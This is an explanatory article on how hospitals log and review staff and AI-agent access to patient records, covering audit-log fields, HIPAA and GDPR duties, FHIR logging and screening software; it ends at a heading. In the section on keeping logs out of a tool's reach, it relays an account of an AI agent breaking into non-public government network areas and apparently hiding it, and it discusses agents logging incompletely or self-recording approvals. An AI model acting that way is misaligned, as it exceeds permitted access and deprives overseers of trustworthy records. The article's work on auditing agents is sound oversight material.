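# Human review of AI and staff access to patient records: who reads the audit logs and what can be left to software

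## What audit logs record and why hospitals check access afterwards

An electronic health record (EHR) is the computer system in which a hospital keeps its patients' diagnoses, test results, prescriptions, and doctors' and nurses' notes. Whenever a person or program opens a patient's record, the system automatically records in an audit log who or what opened which record, when, and what they did there. Hospitals use the log to find improper access, meaning access without a legitimate work reason. For example, it is improper for a nurse to look up a neighbour's test results out of curiosity, even if the system permits it.

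Hospitals run clinical AI tools that read or write patient records. One tool may summarise a long history before an appointment, and another may draft the note afterwards. The audit log records their accesses alongside those of staff, sometimes under the login of the clinician who started the tool. Hospitals also run separate screening software, some of which uses AI, to read the log and pick out accesses that look wrong. A human reviewer then decides whether an access was proper. Reviewers usually work in or with the office of the privacy officer, who is responsible for patient confidentiality and is called an information governance professional in the NHS.

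How much of this checking a hospital can leave to software depends first on what the log contains.

### One log entry, field by field

Rule, Chiang and Hribar, in *Using electronic health record audit logs to study clinical activity*, print a short sample log. One of its lines has these five fields:

| Field | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 05/12/2019 13:04:52 | When the action took place, to the second |
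| User | DOEJOHN | The login account |
| Record | 105837489 | The number of the patient's record |
| Action | View Problem List | The user looked at the list of the patient's conditions |
| Computer | MED1238 | The machine on which it happened |

The user field identifies an account, so if John Doe left a session open and a colleague used it, the entry would look the same. The record field holds a number, and a reviewer has to look up which patient it belongs to. "View" means that the user read the record without changing it. The computer's name helps only if the reviewer can find out where the computer is, since a reviewer would interpret a view from the patient's own ward differently from one in the billing office.

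Ten seconds later the same account opens a note in the same record, and two seconds after that it opens a note again. The log now has three lines for one access, meaning one user or tool opening one patient's record. A hospital that counts lines will report a much larger total than one that counts accesses.

None of the five fields records the reason for the access. To learn whether Doe was treating this patient, a reviewer has to check other sources, such as the staff rota or the appointment list, or ask Doe. Rule and colleagues explain that nearly all EHRs in the United States record who opened which record, when, and what action they took. Whether the log includes other details, such as the computer used, depends on the vendor. Vendors also differ in how finely they divide actions and what they call them.

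An audit log is good evidence that an account opened a record, but poor evidence of why, or of how long anyone spent reading. In the same sample, an account named SMITHJANE opens a patient summary at 13:05:32 and again at 13:13:32. Smith may have spent those eight minutes reading, or may have been at a bedside with the screen still on. Huilgol, Adler‐Milstein and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care*, warn that a session left open inflates the apparent time of use, while several windows open at once can leave some use uncounted. In one study that Rule and colleagues reviewed, EHR time per patient visit was 4.3 minutes according to the log and 3.0 minutes by direct observation. Only 9 of the 85 studies in their review had checked their log measures by watching people work.

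### Why access stays broad

To prevent improper access by limiting employees to their own patients' records, a hospital's system would have to know in advance who those patients are. *Detecting inappropriate access to electronic health records using collaborative filtering* (Menon, Jiang and colleagues, 2013) lists the obstacles: emergency teams form without warning, staff move between sites, and job titles and roles keep changing, especially in teaching hospitals. A list of permitted readers could be out of date within hours.

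Many hospitals give clinical staff wide access to patient records and check the log afterwards, because a rule that is too strict can lock out a doctor who is treating an unconscious patient and needs to know about allergies and current medicines. These hospitals accept the risk that looser rules will let a curious clerk read something private.

"Break-the-glass" access is a middle course in which the system blocks a record by default, but a clinician can override the block in an emergency by giving a reason. The hospital logs the override and reviews it later. In practice the override can become routine. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the logs of a hospital that relied heavily on such exceptions and found them too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. Many of the reasons were preset or uninformative, and the log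 was too large to audit for misuse. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* gives figures from Norway in which about 45% of users (12,298 people) had authorised themselves to open records, and together had opened about half of 100,000 patients' records this way.

When nearly half of all users override the block, an override is weak evidence that an access was improper. Rostad and Edsberg concluded that more structured logging would let a hospital see which exceptions reflect ordinary work and change its access rules to fit, leaving fewer exceptions to explain.

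Menon and colleagues acknowledge that by the time a hospital checks access, the harm may already have happened. An employee who has read a celebrity's diagnosis will still know it after the review. Much of the protection therefore has to come from deterrence, which works only if staff know that someone reads the log. For this reason, Sweden's data protection authority (IMY), in *Systematic follow-ups of logs*, tells care providers to inform staff about log checks and the consequences of reading patient data without authorisation. Those consequences can include dismissal, as in Nottingham.

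### The legal duty to keep and review logs

In the United States, the duty comes from the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), which covers health care providers, insurers and the companies that handle patient data for them. The rule's audit controls standard, 45 CFR 164.312(b), requires these organisations to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems containing electronic health information. eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards* allows these mechanisms to be hardware, software or procedures. Under 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(D), organisations must also have procedures for regularly reviewing records of system activity, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) lists audit logs and access reports among those records. The same part of the rule requires organisations to sanction staff who break their security policies.

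Neither provision sets how often a hospital must review its logs or how many entries it must check, and neither requires a person to do the reading. Hospitals therefore have considerable freedom to divide the work between people and software. The rule also covers clinical AI tools, because it limits access to "persons or software programs" that have been granted access rights.

In January 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed much more specific requirements. *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025) would require technology that records and monitors all activity in real time, looks for signs of unauthorised people or actions, and alerts staff. Organisations would also need written procedures for reviewing the activity of "persons and technology assets", a phrase broad enough to cover a clinical AI tool.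 They would have to specify how often reviews take place, document each one, and test the procedures at least once a year. Software would monitor activity continuously, and people would respond to its alerts and carry out periodic reviews.

HHS has not adopted the proposal. TechTarget's *OCR director defends HIPAA updates* reported that in March 2026 Paula Stannard, director of HHS's Office for Civil Rights, said the office was still working through about 4,700 comments and had not decided which changes, if any, to finalise. By July the government's regulatory agenda listed the rule as a "long-term action", and the projected date for final action had moved from May 2026 to July 2027, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). In November the EHR Association, the trade body for EHR vendors, still saw a fresh proposal as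 a possible next step, and it is calling for one (*HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources*, 2026). The existing Security Rule remains in force. HHS did finalise a HIPAA rule on 16 November 2026, but National Law Review's *HHS Issues Long-Awaited HIPAA Privacy Rule Updates* (2026) explains that it amends the Privacy Rule, which governs how organisations may use and share health information and how patients obtain their own.

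European law sets a more general duty. Article 5(1)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to protect personal data against unauthorised or unlawful processing, and under Article 32 they should regularly test their security measures where the risk calls for it. The GDPR does not explicitly require hospitals to keep an audit log, but its accountability principle requires organisations to be able to prove their compliance at any time. The Hellenic Data Protection Authority's *The accountability principle* traces this requirement to Articles 5(2), 24 and 32. A hospital that gives its staff broad access would struggle to meet it without a log that someone reads.

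National rules can be more specific. In Sweden, logs must show the action, the care unit, the time, the member of staff and the patient. The Swedish data protection authority, IMY, also expects care providers to have a written procedure stating how many log entries they will check, how often, and how they will select them. It prefers a selection that combines set criteria with some random choice. IMY gives no general number of entries to check because, it says, the quality of a check depends on more than how many entries it covers.

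The EU is now extending the duty to manufacturers of EHR systems. Its regulation on the European Health Data Space requires those systems to include a logging component (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2022)197*). The regulation entered into force in March 2025 and applies in stages from March 2027 (EU Monitor, *Regulation 2025/327*, 2025). Patients will gain a right to information about access to their data (European Parliament, *European Health Data Space*), and some will presumably ask about entries that no reviewer has looked at.

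### From millions of accesses to one decision

These laws require hospitals to record more than anyone could read. Menon and colleagues used data from two large Boston hospitals whose EHR databases held 34.1 million accesses from six months of 2009, or close to 190,000 a day. At one minute each, reading them all once would take about 568,000 hours.

Security experts labelled 1,504 of those accesses, about one in 22,700, as violations or as safe. They labelled so few because each judgement takes a long time. Menon and colleagues report that security officers analyse every case at length and can generally handle no more than a few hundred per review period.

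UNC Health's *Auditing Access to Electronic Medical Record* describes how the North Carolina hospital system uses screening software to combine personnel data with activity reports from the EHR. This lets the software detect when an employee has opened the record of a co-worker, relative, neighbour or well-known person, which it could not do from the audit log alone.

Suppose that John Doe from the sample log shares a surname with the patient whose problem list he viewed, and that the patient has no recent appointment in Doe's department. The software flags the access for review. A reviewer then opens a case, a file for evidence about the flag, and looks for a work reason for the access. At UNC Health, the privacy office must follow up on every alert, and it consults the employee's supervisor and the personnel department when necessary. If Doe was covering a colleague's shift, the reviewer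 closes the case. If no work reason emerges, the case moves to the hospital's procedures for privacy incidents and sanctions, where people decide whether to make a finding against Doe.

### Four measures of screening

Four figures measure how well the software identifies improper access. The example below uses invented numbers for a hospital where 10 of 10,000 accesses are improper.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
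|---|---|---|---|
| Improper accesses | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Proper accesses | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | 108 | 9,892 | 10,000 |

- **Base rate** is the share of all accesses that are improper: 10 out of 10,000, or 0.1%.
- **Sensitivity** is the share of improper accesses that the software flags: 8 out of 10, or 80%.
- **False positive rate** is the share of proper accesses that it flags: 100 out of 9,990, or about 1%.
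- **Precision** is the share of flags that turn out to be improper accesses: 8 out of 108, or about 7%.

A false positive rate of 1% sounds excellent, yet the reviewer in this example clears more than twelve proper accesses for every improper one. The reason is that proper accesses are so much more common. The four figures are tied together by a formula:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

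If the base rate falls to one improper access in 10,000 and the software performs exactly as before, precision drops to about 0.8%.

The formula also shows why the Boston labels need careful handling. The officers tended to identify suspicious users first and then sample those users' accesses, so the 1,504 labelled accesses were not a random sample. They included about one violation for every seven safe accesses, a ratio that reflects how the officers searched and would be alarming as a hospital's base rate. On a set with that mix, software with the invented example's 80% sensitivity and 1% false positive rate would reach a precision of about 92%, against 7% in the invented hospital.

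## Recording what AI tools do so that a person can interpret it

A reviewer who receives a flag starts with the name in the log. That name can be misleading when the records were opened by an AI agent, a clinical AI tool that plans and carries out several steps by itself. If the agent works under a doctor's login, the log will show the doctor opening records that only the software opened.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) reports that systems often log an agent's calls exactly as they log the user's own actions. In a hospital, a doctor may therefore be wrongly blamed for opening a neighbour's record when the agent opened it, or may open the record and blame the agent.

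A hospital could instead run the agent under a service account, which is a login for software. If every user's requests go through the same account, however, the log shows which tool opened a record but not who asked it to. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "attribution gap" when a system accepts a call as genuine but nobody can trace it to a task that a person authorised.

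Agents also open records in bulk. If a doctor asks an agent which of a clinic's 400 diabetic patients are overdue for an eye test, that single request may open 400 records. This adds review work, and it looks much like data theft to anyone who cannot see the doctor's request.

### One request in two logs

Suppose that Dr Lund, at the start of a shift, asks an AI agent to summarise the patients on Ward 6. The ward list has 29 names. The agent opens 30 charts in 40 seconds, because it looks patients up by name and one of them shares a name with a radiographer at the hospital. An ordinary audit log of this invented case might begin like this:

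| Time | User | Record | Action | Computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 07:02:14 | LUNDM | 20771904 | View Chart Summary | APPSRV04 |
| 07:02:15 | LUNDM | 20638851 | View Chart Summary | APPSRV04 |
| 07:02:17 | LUNDM | 20915326 | View Chart Summary | APPSRV04 |

Another 27 lines follow. The third line shows that the radiographer's chart was opened. Screening software that looks for staff opening co-workers' records would probably flag it, and the reviewer would find no appointment or referral to explain why Lund had opened the chart. The speed of the entries and the computer name, which belongs to a server, suggest that software was opening the records. But the reviewer couldn't tell from either which software it was or what Lund had asked for.

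A better log would hold the following about the same access:

| Field | Entry | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|
| Request | No. 58213, 07:02:11, "Summarise the patients on Ward 6" | Agent's platform |
| Asked by | Dr M. Lund (LUNDM) | EHR |
| Opened by | Ward summary agent, version 4.2 | EHR |
| Record | 20915326 | EHR |
| Tool call | Search by name, then open chart summary | EHR |
| Used in the answer | No: date of birth did not match the ward list | Agent's platform |
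| Approval | None requested | EHR |
| Outcome | Chart summary sent to the agent | EHR |

The reviewer can now see that Lund asked about the ward and that the agent opened the wrong chart. The hospital still has to deal with an access that had no work-related reason, but the person to call is whoever maintains the agent's search, which should use record numbers instead of names. The request number also lets the reviewer treat all 30 accesses as one piece of work.

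### What each field tells the reviewer

US hospitals can find a request for much of this in the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026). The Council is a coalition of health care organisations and their suppliers that advises the government on threats to the sector. Its guide is voluntary, although it uses "must" for what it considers baseline requirements. For every action by an agent, it wants the log to show:

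- what the agent did, and which data it read or changed
- the goal or condition that triggered the action
- the agent's reasoning, as far as the system can capture it
- which human authorised the agent's operation

The guide also rules out running AI systems under shared human accounts and requires the audit trail to attribute each action to both the AI system and the human who authorised its operation.

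The human who "authorised the operation" might be taken to mean the manager who approved the tool for the whole hospital, whose name would be the same on every entry. A reviewer needs the name of the person who made the particular request. For agents that run on a schedule, the log should show the schedule and the employee responsible for it.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes how both names can reach the log. When the agent contacts another system, it presents a credential with separate identifiers for the user and the agent. The receiving system checks the credential and writes both identifiers into its own log. In the ward example, the credential would identify the summary agent as acting for Lund, so the EHR would not have to rely on the agent's own log for either name.

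The version matters because vendors change their models and instructions. If the hospital learns that version 4.2 mixes up patients who share a name, it can search for every access by that version. The Health Sector Coordinating Council asks hospitals to keep an inventory of deployed versions, including the version of the underlying model. If the hospital keeps this inventory up to date, a reviewer could work out the version from the date of the access.

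The original request can easily disappear from the logs when one agent passes work to another. If the ward agent asked a second agent for recent laboratory results, the second agent's log would show a request from another program, with no mention of Lund or Ward 6. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that agents in the middle of a chain may discard or shorten the original task. It adds that the logs of every system in the chain must stay consistent and searchable for as long as an investigation may need them. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, would have every entry record who requested the action, which agent planned it, which agent executed it, which tool it used, under whose authority, and which rules applied. If an entry records only that "the agent decided X", a reviewer cannot tell from it whether the agent was following an instruction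 or acting on its own initiative.

The log needs separate fields for "records read" and "records used in the answer." *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends logging the material that actually entered the model's input, rather than everything the agent could have looked up. For a privacy reviewer, the list of opened records matters most, since the radiographer's chart was exposed to the software whether or not it shaped the summary. The list of records that reached the model helps establish what Lund could have learned, though some of them may not have affected the answer.

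Each tool call, a request the agent sends to another system, should have its own log entry. In the example, the search by name explains the mistake, and an entry covering only the final summary would have omitted that search.

An approval field shows whether a person agreed to a step before the agent took it. The Health Sector Coordinating Council lists actions that should need human approval, including changing the medical record, submitting orders, and opening records "beyond the immediate clinical context". Opening the radiographer's chart fits the last description, but the agent had misidentified it as a ward patient's chart, so nothing would have prompted a request for approval. The approval step would work only if another system compared each record with the ward list.

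The outcome field should also record failures. An agent that tries to open 50 restricted records and is refused each time has exposed nothing, but someone ought to find out why it tried.

### Carrying the fields in FHIR

Hospitals can store most of these fields in a common format called FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard for exchanging health data from the standards organisation HL7. FHIR divides data into small structured records called "resources". An AuditEvent resource describes something that happened, such as a read. A Provenance resource describes how a piece of data came to be in its current state. According to HL7's *Resource AuditEvent*, the application that responds to a request often creates both, but the application that starts a change to the data prepares the Provenance.

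FHIR calls any participant an "agent", including people, organisations, devices and software. Lund and the AI agent would both be agents in this sense, so the table below uses "participant" instead.

| What the reviewer needs | AuditEvent | Provenance |
|---|---|---|
| The tool and its version | Participant that points to a Device | Participant that points to a Device |
| The person it acted for | Participant marked as the requestor | Participant, with an on-behalf-of field |
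| The task or request | "basedOn", plus a purpose of use | The prompt, stored as a document |
| The record it opened | "patient" and "entity" | No direct equivalent |
| The records given to the AI | No dedicated field | "entity" |
| The tool call | Event code, action and query | No direct equivalent |
| Approval | A separate event | The person who verified the output |
| The outcome | Success or failure | The data that the AI created or changed |

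AuditEvent requires only a code for the type of event, the time of recording, at least one participant, and the identity of the system that reported the event. The requestor marker, patient, task and outcome are optional. An entry that listed Lund as the only participant would therefore meet the standard but be as hard to interpret as the first log above. A hospital that wants the second log has to ask its vendors for the optional fields by name.

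A single search can also expose many patients' records. In *AuditEvent for Patient*, Moehrke (2019), who co-chairs HL7's security group, advises that for privacy purposes the server should wait for the search results and then write one AuditEvent for each patient exposed. Under this rule, the ward summary would produce at least 30 AuditEvents. Without a shared request number, the reviewer would have to use their timestamps to work out which ones belong together.

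Chains of participants are harder to interpret. According to an entry on HL7's issue tracker, when an AuditEvent lists many participants, it becomes unclear who was acting for whom. The entry was prompted by a case involving two clinicians working for different organisations, but the same problem would arise with a doctor, a planning agent and two helper agents. The current AuditEvent has no field for recording who acted for whom, although Provenance does.

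HL7's next release of FHIR, which is still in ballot, would help a little. It would let "basedOn" point to any kind of resource, whereas the current version allows only seven, such as a care plan or a task, and it would add a free-text description for each item of data involved.

Provenance also has a gap, because it covers only data that somebody created or changed. If Lund's agent saves the ward summary in the EHR, a Provenance can list the charts the agent used. If the summary only appears on a screen and then disappears, it has no Provenance, and the AuditEvents are the only record. Hospitals that want to know later what a doctor was shown will have to keep the summaries.

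HL7's draft guide *AI Transparency on FHIR* covers the saved summary. It requires a short label on every resource that AI produced or altered. A fuller Provenance resource is optional and can hold the model and version, the prompt, the patient data that the AI received, and the person who checked the result. Because it is optional, its absence does not show that AI played no part.

The mandatory label is recent. In August 2026, Health Samurai's *AI Transparency on FHIR walkthrough* (2026) reported that developers could still choose either mechanism, and that nearly everyone in HL7's online discussion wanted the label made compulsory. At the same meeting, a developer described a product that follows the guide in two German practices with about ten doctors. The software transcribes speech, masks the patient's identity, and has a language model suggest entries for the record, which a doctor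 approves before the system saves them. Moehrke acknowledged that the guide does not address chains of AI models. The German team handles its chain by saving the transcript separately, with its own Provenance, before the next model uses it.

US regulation is less developed. Roberts and Kowalczyk (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare*, write that federal health IT proposals and the Food and Drug Administration's January 2026 guidance on decision support mostly describe systems whose output an expert will weigh. Agents take actions themselves, faster than anyone can watch, so a hospital has to supervise them largely through the record they leave. Roberts and Kowalczyk want audit logs, which now hold single entries about who accessed which record, to let a person reconstruct sequences of actions.

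### What an entry is evidence of

Even a complete log entry can mislead someone who takes its name literally. When an AI agent triggers a "View Chart Summary" event, the EHR has sent a chart summary to software and possibly no human saw it, although the name suggests that a person looked at a screen.

Lund can also learn about patients without opening their charts. The finished summary tells Lund something about 29 patients, but a log that records only chart openings does not capture Lund reading it. HL7 says that systems should record events in which data is handled in ways that expose it to users, and delivering an AI summary seems to qualify. Logging the delivery would show the reviewer when a person, rather than a program, could first have seen the information.

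Two vendors can follow the FHIR standard and still name the same event differently. FHIR has a fixed list for basic actions such as create, read, update and delete, but offers only examples for more specific event codes. A reviewer who changes hospitals may therefore have to learn new names, and screening software set up for one product may misread another product's log.

Only a few studies in Rule and colleagues' review checked logs against direct observation. Those studies looked at people working at computers and mostly measured time, so they give little guidance on how accurately a log reflects an AI agent's work.

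Hospitals can test an AI agent's audit log themselves at modest cost. An analyst creates ten fictitious patient records, gives the agent a request that should open six of them, and compares the log with what the agent did. The test would show whether the log contains all six accesses, whether it attributes them to the agent and the right user, and what the vendor's event names mean in practice. It would be worth repeating after each update.

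### Keeping the log out of the tool's reach

The last column of the second log above shows who recorded each field. This matters because a reviewer can rely on a log only to the extent that the tool being logged could not influence its contents.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives a simple proof that an agent's own log cannot establish that it is complete. Suppose an agent opens 30 charts and logs all 30, or opens 31 and logs the same 30. The log is identical in both cases, so no method of reviewing that log alone can determine whether the extra access took place, and a sound rule must return "undecidable". If the EHR server keeps its own log and that log has 31 entries, it refutes the agent's claim to have opened only 30.

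The argument holds even if the agent is honest, because a crash or a programming error can also drop an entry. Deliberate concealment is a realistic worry too. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) relays a Cloud Security Alliance account of an OpenAI agent that was researching public health spending in Australia. According to that account, the agent broke into non-public parts of a government network holding information on the national health programme, and appeared to try to hide what it had done.

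Approvals need the same protection. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* notes that agents often record their own approvals. If the only evidence that Lund approved a step is a line written by the agent, the reviewer cannot tell whether the approval happened. The hospital can avoid this by having Lund approve the step in a separate system that makes its own entry.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council asks for tamper-resistant logs and says that AI systems must not be able to change their own permissions or create new credentials. FHIR servers generally reject requests to edit or delete an AuditEvent. This offers little protection if the agent also has a password to the underlying database, so the hospital should check what else the agent's credentials allow.

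It helps to have several systems record the same event. HL7 expects duplicate entries, because both the application and the server should log the event, and it treats conflicts between them as a sign of a security problem. But an EHR server can log only the requests that reach it. If the agent copies 30 charts and sends them to an outside service, the evidence of the transfer will be in the hospital's network logs.

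An agent can also write an account of its reasons, and *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* describes a way to check part of it. While the agent records its plan, steps and reasoning, three other programs separately record its tool calls, commands and changes to files. Another program then compares the two records and scores the accuracy of the agent's account. The agent cannot write this score itself. The paper's example is a database failure, but a hospital could similarly compare an agent's account with the EHR's log.

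A good score would show that the agent described its actions correctly. It would reveal little about the agent's reasons, because none of the three programs can detect reasons. A language model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text, and it can write a plausible one whatever led to the access. Suppose the ward agent had written that it opened the radiographer's chart to check for drug interactions. A reviewer could check whether the agent opened the medication list, but even if it had, that would not prove the stated reason. Such explanations can suggest where to look, but they are weak evidence that an access was proper.

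### Tools that the log misses

A reviewer can't interpret a log entry by a "ward summary agent" without knowing what that agent is, who is responsible for it, and which records it is supposed to open, so hospitals need an inventory of clinical AI tools. The Health Sector Coordinating Council says the inventory must include every service account, access key and certificate that belongs to an AI system, and it wants hospitals to mark the tools that can take actions.

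The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) recommends treating AI agents as a new category of insider. The hospital should document each agent's identity, permissions and normal behaviour so that staff can recognise when it behaves unusually. The guide also warns that many organisations discover AI that nobody assessed when they draw up an inventory. Some of it arrived through software updates for medical devices, and some through newly activated features in EHR systems.

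A reviewer can compare the accounts in the audit log with the inventory, and any software account that appears only in the log needs an explanation. The comparison will miss tools that run under a clinician's own login.

AI tools deployed without formal IT approval may be common. Bettelheim reports on a 2026 survey of 250 health security and AI strategy officials, commissioned by the digital security company Imprivata. In the survey, 72% said that AI tools or agents were being deployed without formal IT approval. Agents were in production at 28% of organisations, and another 44% were piloting or testing them. Imprivata has a commercial interest in the problem, and the 72% figure is the share of officials who reported unapproved deployment, not the share of tools that lack approval. Even if the true share is half as large, many inventories will have gaps.

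Some tools never touch the EHR. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025) describes a case at a Canadian hospital. On 23 September 2024, Otter.ai, an AI transcription tool that the hospital had not approved, joined and recorded a virtual meeting where physicians were discussing patients with liver disease. The tool belonged to a physician who had left the hospital in June 2023. He had used his personal email address for the meeting group, and the organiser had never removed him from the invitation. When he installed Otter.ai on his own device more than a year after leaving, it found the meeting in his calendar. Scassa, in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*, observes that the physician's AI agent attended even though he had stopped going to these meetings himself.

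The physicians discussed seven patients who were in the hospital for treatment. Afterwards the tool automatically emailed the meeting's participants a summary with access to the transcript. The material included the patients' names, diagnoses and treatment. Of the 65 people on the recipient list, 53 told the hospital that they had deleted the email or never received it. The other 12 appeared to have left the hospital.

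Checking the EHR's audit log would not have uncovered this breach, because the tool recorded a conversation and opened no records. The hospital found out because the tool sent the email. The hospital then cancelled the tool's invitation, blocked similar tools on its network, and told the former physician to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but he did not respond. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario concluded that the hospital should have asked Otter.ai directly. The office also recommended checking that departing staff lose all access, including calendar invitations, and requiring hosts of virtual meetings about patients to admit each participant manually.

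## How screening software picks out suspicious accesses

The simplest screening software looks for warning signs, such as a surname shared by the employee and the patient. Other programs look for evidence of ordinary work, such as an appointment, and set aside every access that this evidence explains. Software can also learn from cases that privacy officers have judged, or measure how far an access departs from the usual pattern.

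### Fixed rules

A fixed rule describes a suspicious situation, such as a user and a patient sharing a surname, street or department, and the software flags every access that fits. The reviewer sees the access and the name of the rule that flagged it, so the flag is easy to understand and to explain to the employee.

Rules can also flag unusual volumes of activity. LogRhythm's *Epic Hyperspace App User Guide*, written for hospitals that send Epic EHR logs to LogRhythm's security software, describes one that raises an alarm when the display or printing of patient data rises sharply above its baseline.

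Rules are common, but *Flagging and Ranking Suspicious Accesses in Electronic Health Record Systems* notes that nobody had evaluated them empirically. One obvious worry is coincidence. Suppose that 1% of a hospital's staff and 1% of its patients are called Smith. If staff opened records at random, one access in 10,000 would pair a Smith with a Smith. At the Boston hospitals' rate of about 190,000 accesses a day, the Smiths alone would produce 19 flags daily. Adding up the same product for every surname gives the rate at which the rule would fire by chance:

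chance rate = sum over all surnames of (share of staff with the surname × share of patients with it)

Hedda, Malin and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems*, compared how often rules fired with their theoretically expected rates. In one week of data from a large EHR system, covering 8 million accesses, some rules fired more often than expected, so they were picking up more than coincidence. Such an excess can still have innocent causes. For instance, hospital staff are often treated where they work, and a colleague then has to open their records.

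Hedda and colleagues also found that five simple, ordinary clinical reasons explained 16% to 43% of the high-risk accesses. A longer list of reasons would presumably explain more. Software could remove the flags on explained accesses before a reviewer spent time on them.

A rule misses whatever its author did not think of. A surname rule will not catch a clerk who looks up an ex-partner, a sister with a married name, or someone who was on the local news that morning.

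### Explanation-based auditing

Hedda's five reasons filtered suspicious accesses. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, had earlier built a whole method on the same idea. Their software searches the hospital's other data for a connection between the patient and the user, and leaves only the accesses without one for review. Each type of connection is an "explanation template", which the software runs as a database query, so one template can explain many thousands of accesses.

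Take John Doe's access from the sample log, and suppose that the patient had an appointment with Doe at 13:00 that day. The appointment template follows this path:

| Step | Where the software looks | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Record field in the audit log | 105837489 |
| 2 | Patient field in the appointments table | 105837489 |
| 3 | Doctor field in the same appointment | DOEJOHN |
| 4 | User field in the audit log | DOEJOHN |

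The path leads from the patient in the log entry to the user in the same entry, so it explains the access. An appointment with somebody else would not by itself explain why Doe looked at the record. A longer template can explain the access if the appointment was with a doctor in Doe's department. The software can turn either path into a sentence for the reviewer, such as "The patient had an appointment with Doe at 13:00." An access either has an explanation or does not, so the reviewer has no probability to interpret.

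Fabbri and LeFevre tried the method on a week of data from the University of Michigan Health System, in which 12,000 users made 4.5 million accesses to the records of 124,000 patients. Four handwritten templates explained 90% of the accesses. That figure overstates how well the method works, because one of the templates was "this user has opened this record before", and most accesses were repeats. Among accesses where a user opened a record for the first time, appointments, visits and documents explained only about 11%, although 75% involved a patient with such an event on file. The event often named a different member of staff. Hospitals book appointments with the doctor, and the booking does not name the nurse who works with that doctor.

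To fill this gap, Fabbri and LeFevre inferred from the log who works with whom. If *n* users opened a patient's record, the tie between each pair grows by 1/*n*². A record opened by only two people adds 1/4 to their tie, while one opened by 50 adds 1/2,500 to each pair's. A clustering program then divides the users into groups with strong internal ties. One group matched the cancer centre. Another matched psychiatric care and included medical students, some of whom were on rotation there that week. With these groups added, the software explained over 94% of all accesses on the test day.

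At 4.5 million accesses a week, the other 6% would still come to about 270,000. The unexplained accesses came disproportionately from nurses who help with drips all over the hospital, anaesthetists, medical records staff and the paging service, whose work often involves no recorded appointment. When Fabbri and LeFevre added data on laboratory, medication and radiology orders, the share of first accesses they could explain by a direct link rose from 13% to 34%. Fabbri later formed a company, Maize Analytics, to sell the method. In its pitch in Internet2's *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* (2017), the company claimed it would filter out 95% to 99% of accesses.

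Software that explains more accesses will also explain some that it shouldn't. To measure this, Fabbri and LeFevre mixed the real log with an equally large fake one, made by pairing users and patients at random. When they used broad working groups with appointments, visits and documents, about 93% of the explained first accesses were real. Adding laboratory, medication and radiology data lowered the figure to 66%, so about a third of the explained first accesses were fakes that happened to have a connection.

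Even this was an easy test, because people who snoop rarely pick strangers at random. A nurse who opens the record of a colleague being treated on the nurse's own ward will have a path through the working group, whatever the motive. The repeat template has a worse flaw, because an improper first access that nobody catches will count as an explanation for every later one. A hospital could reduce the damage by accepting a repeat only if the first access was itself explained.

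Timing causes the opposite error. In Healthcare IT News' *Cybersecurity 'context' matters when protecting patient data, expert says*, Fabbri describes a doctor who sees a patient and writes the note 24 hours later. A template that matches only same-day appointments would leave that access unexplained.

### Learning from judged cases

A template shows that a work reason was possible, but it doesn't rank the accesses that remain. Supervised learning ranks them with a program trained on accesses that people have already judged. The program uses the features of each judged access and its verdict to calculate how much weight each feature should carry. It then applies those weights to the remaining accesses and gives the reviewer a list in order of suspicion.

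In *Using statistical and machine learning to help institutions detect suspicious access*, Boxwala, Kim and colleagues (2011) drew 26 features from two months of access logs and other hospital data. The organisation had about 40,000 users and 1,700 job titles, too many to write a rule about what each job normally involves. Typical features in such studies are whether the user is a physician, whether the patient had a clinic visit within the past week, and whether the user and patient share a last name.

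Privacy officers labelled 1,291 events as suspicious or appropriate. Boxwala and colleagues measured the models by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen suspicious event scores higher than a randomly chosen appropriate one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1, reached 0.91. A support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates the two kinds of event, reached 0.95.

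The more persuasive result came from 58 improper accesses that the hospital had investigated independently of the study. Logistic regression flagged 76% of them and the support vector machine 79%, while a simpler baseline method flagged none. Few published tests use confirmed violations from outside the training data. But because all 58 accesses were improper, the test could not measure how often the models raise false alarms.

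According to Menon and colleagues, the hospital system also investigated accesses that the model had picked out. One user faced dismissal, and others received warnings and retraining. Some staff had not known that hospital policy forbade them to open family members' records.

Labels are scarce because each one could take an officer several phone calls, emails and an interview with the user's supervisor. Kim, Grillo and colleagues (2011) therefore developed filters, described in *Anomaly and Signature Filtering Improve Classifier Performance For Detection Of Suspicious Access*, to choose the accesses whose labels would improve the model most. However those accesses are chosen, a model trained on officers' verdicts will miss the same kinds of suspicious access that the officers overlook.

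### Scoring the user and patient together

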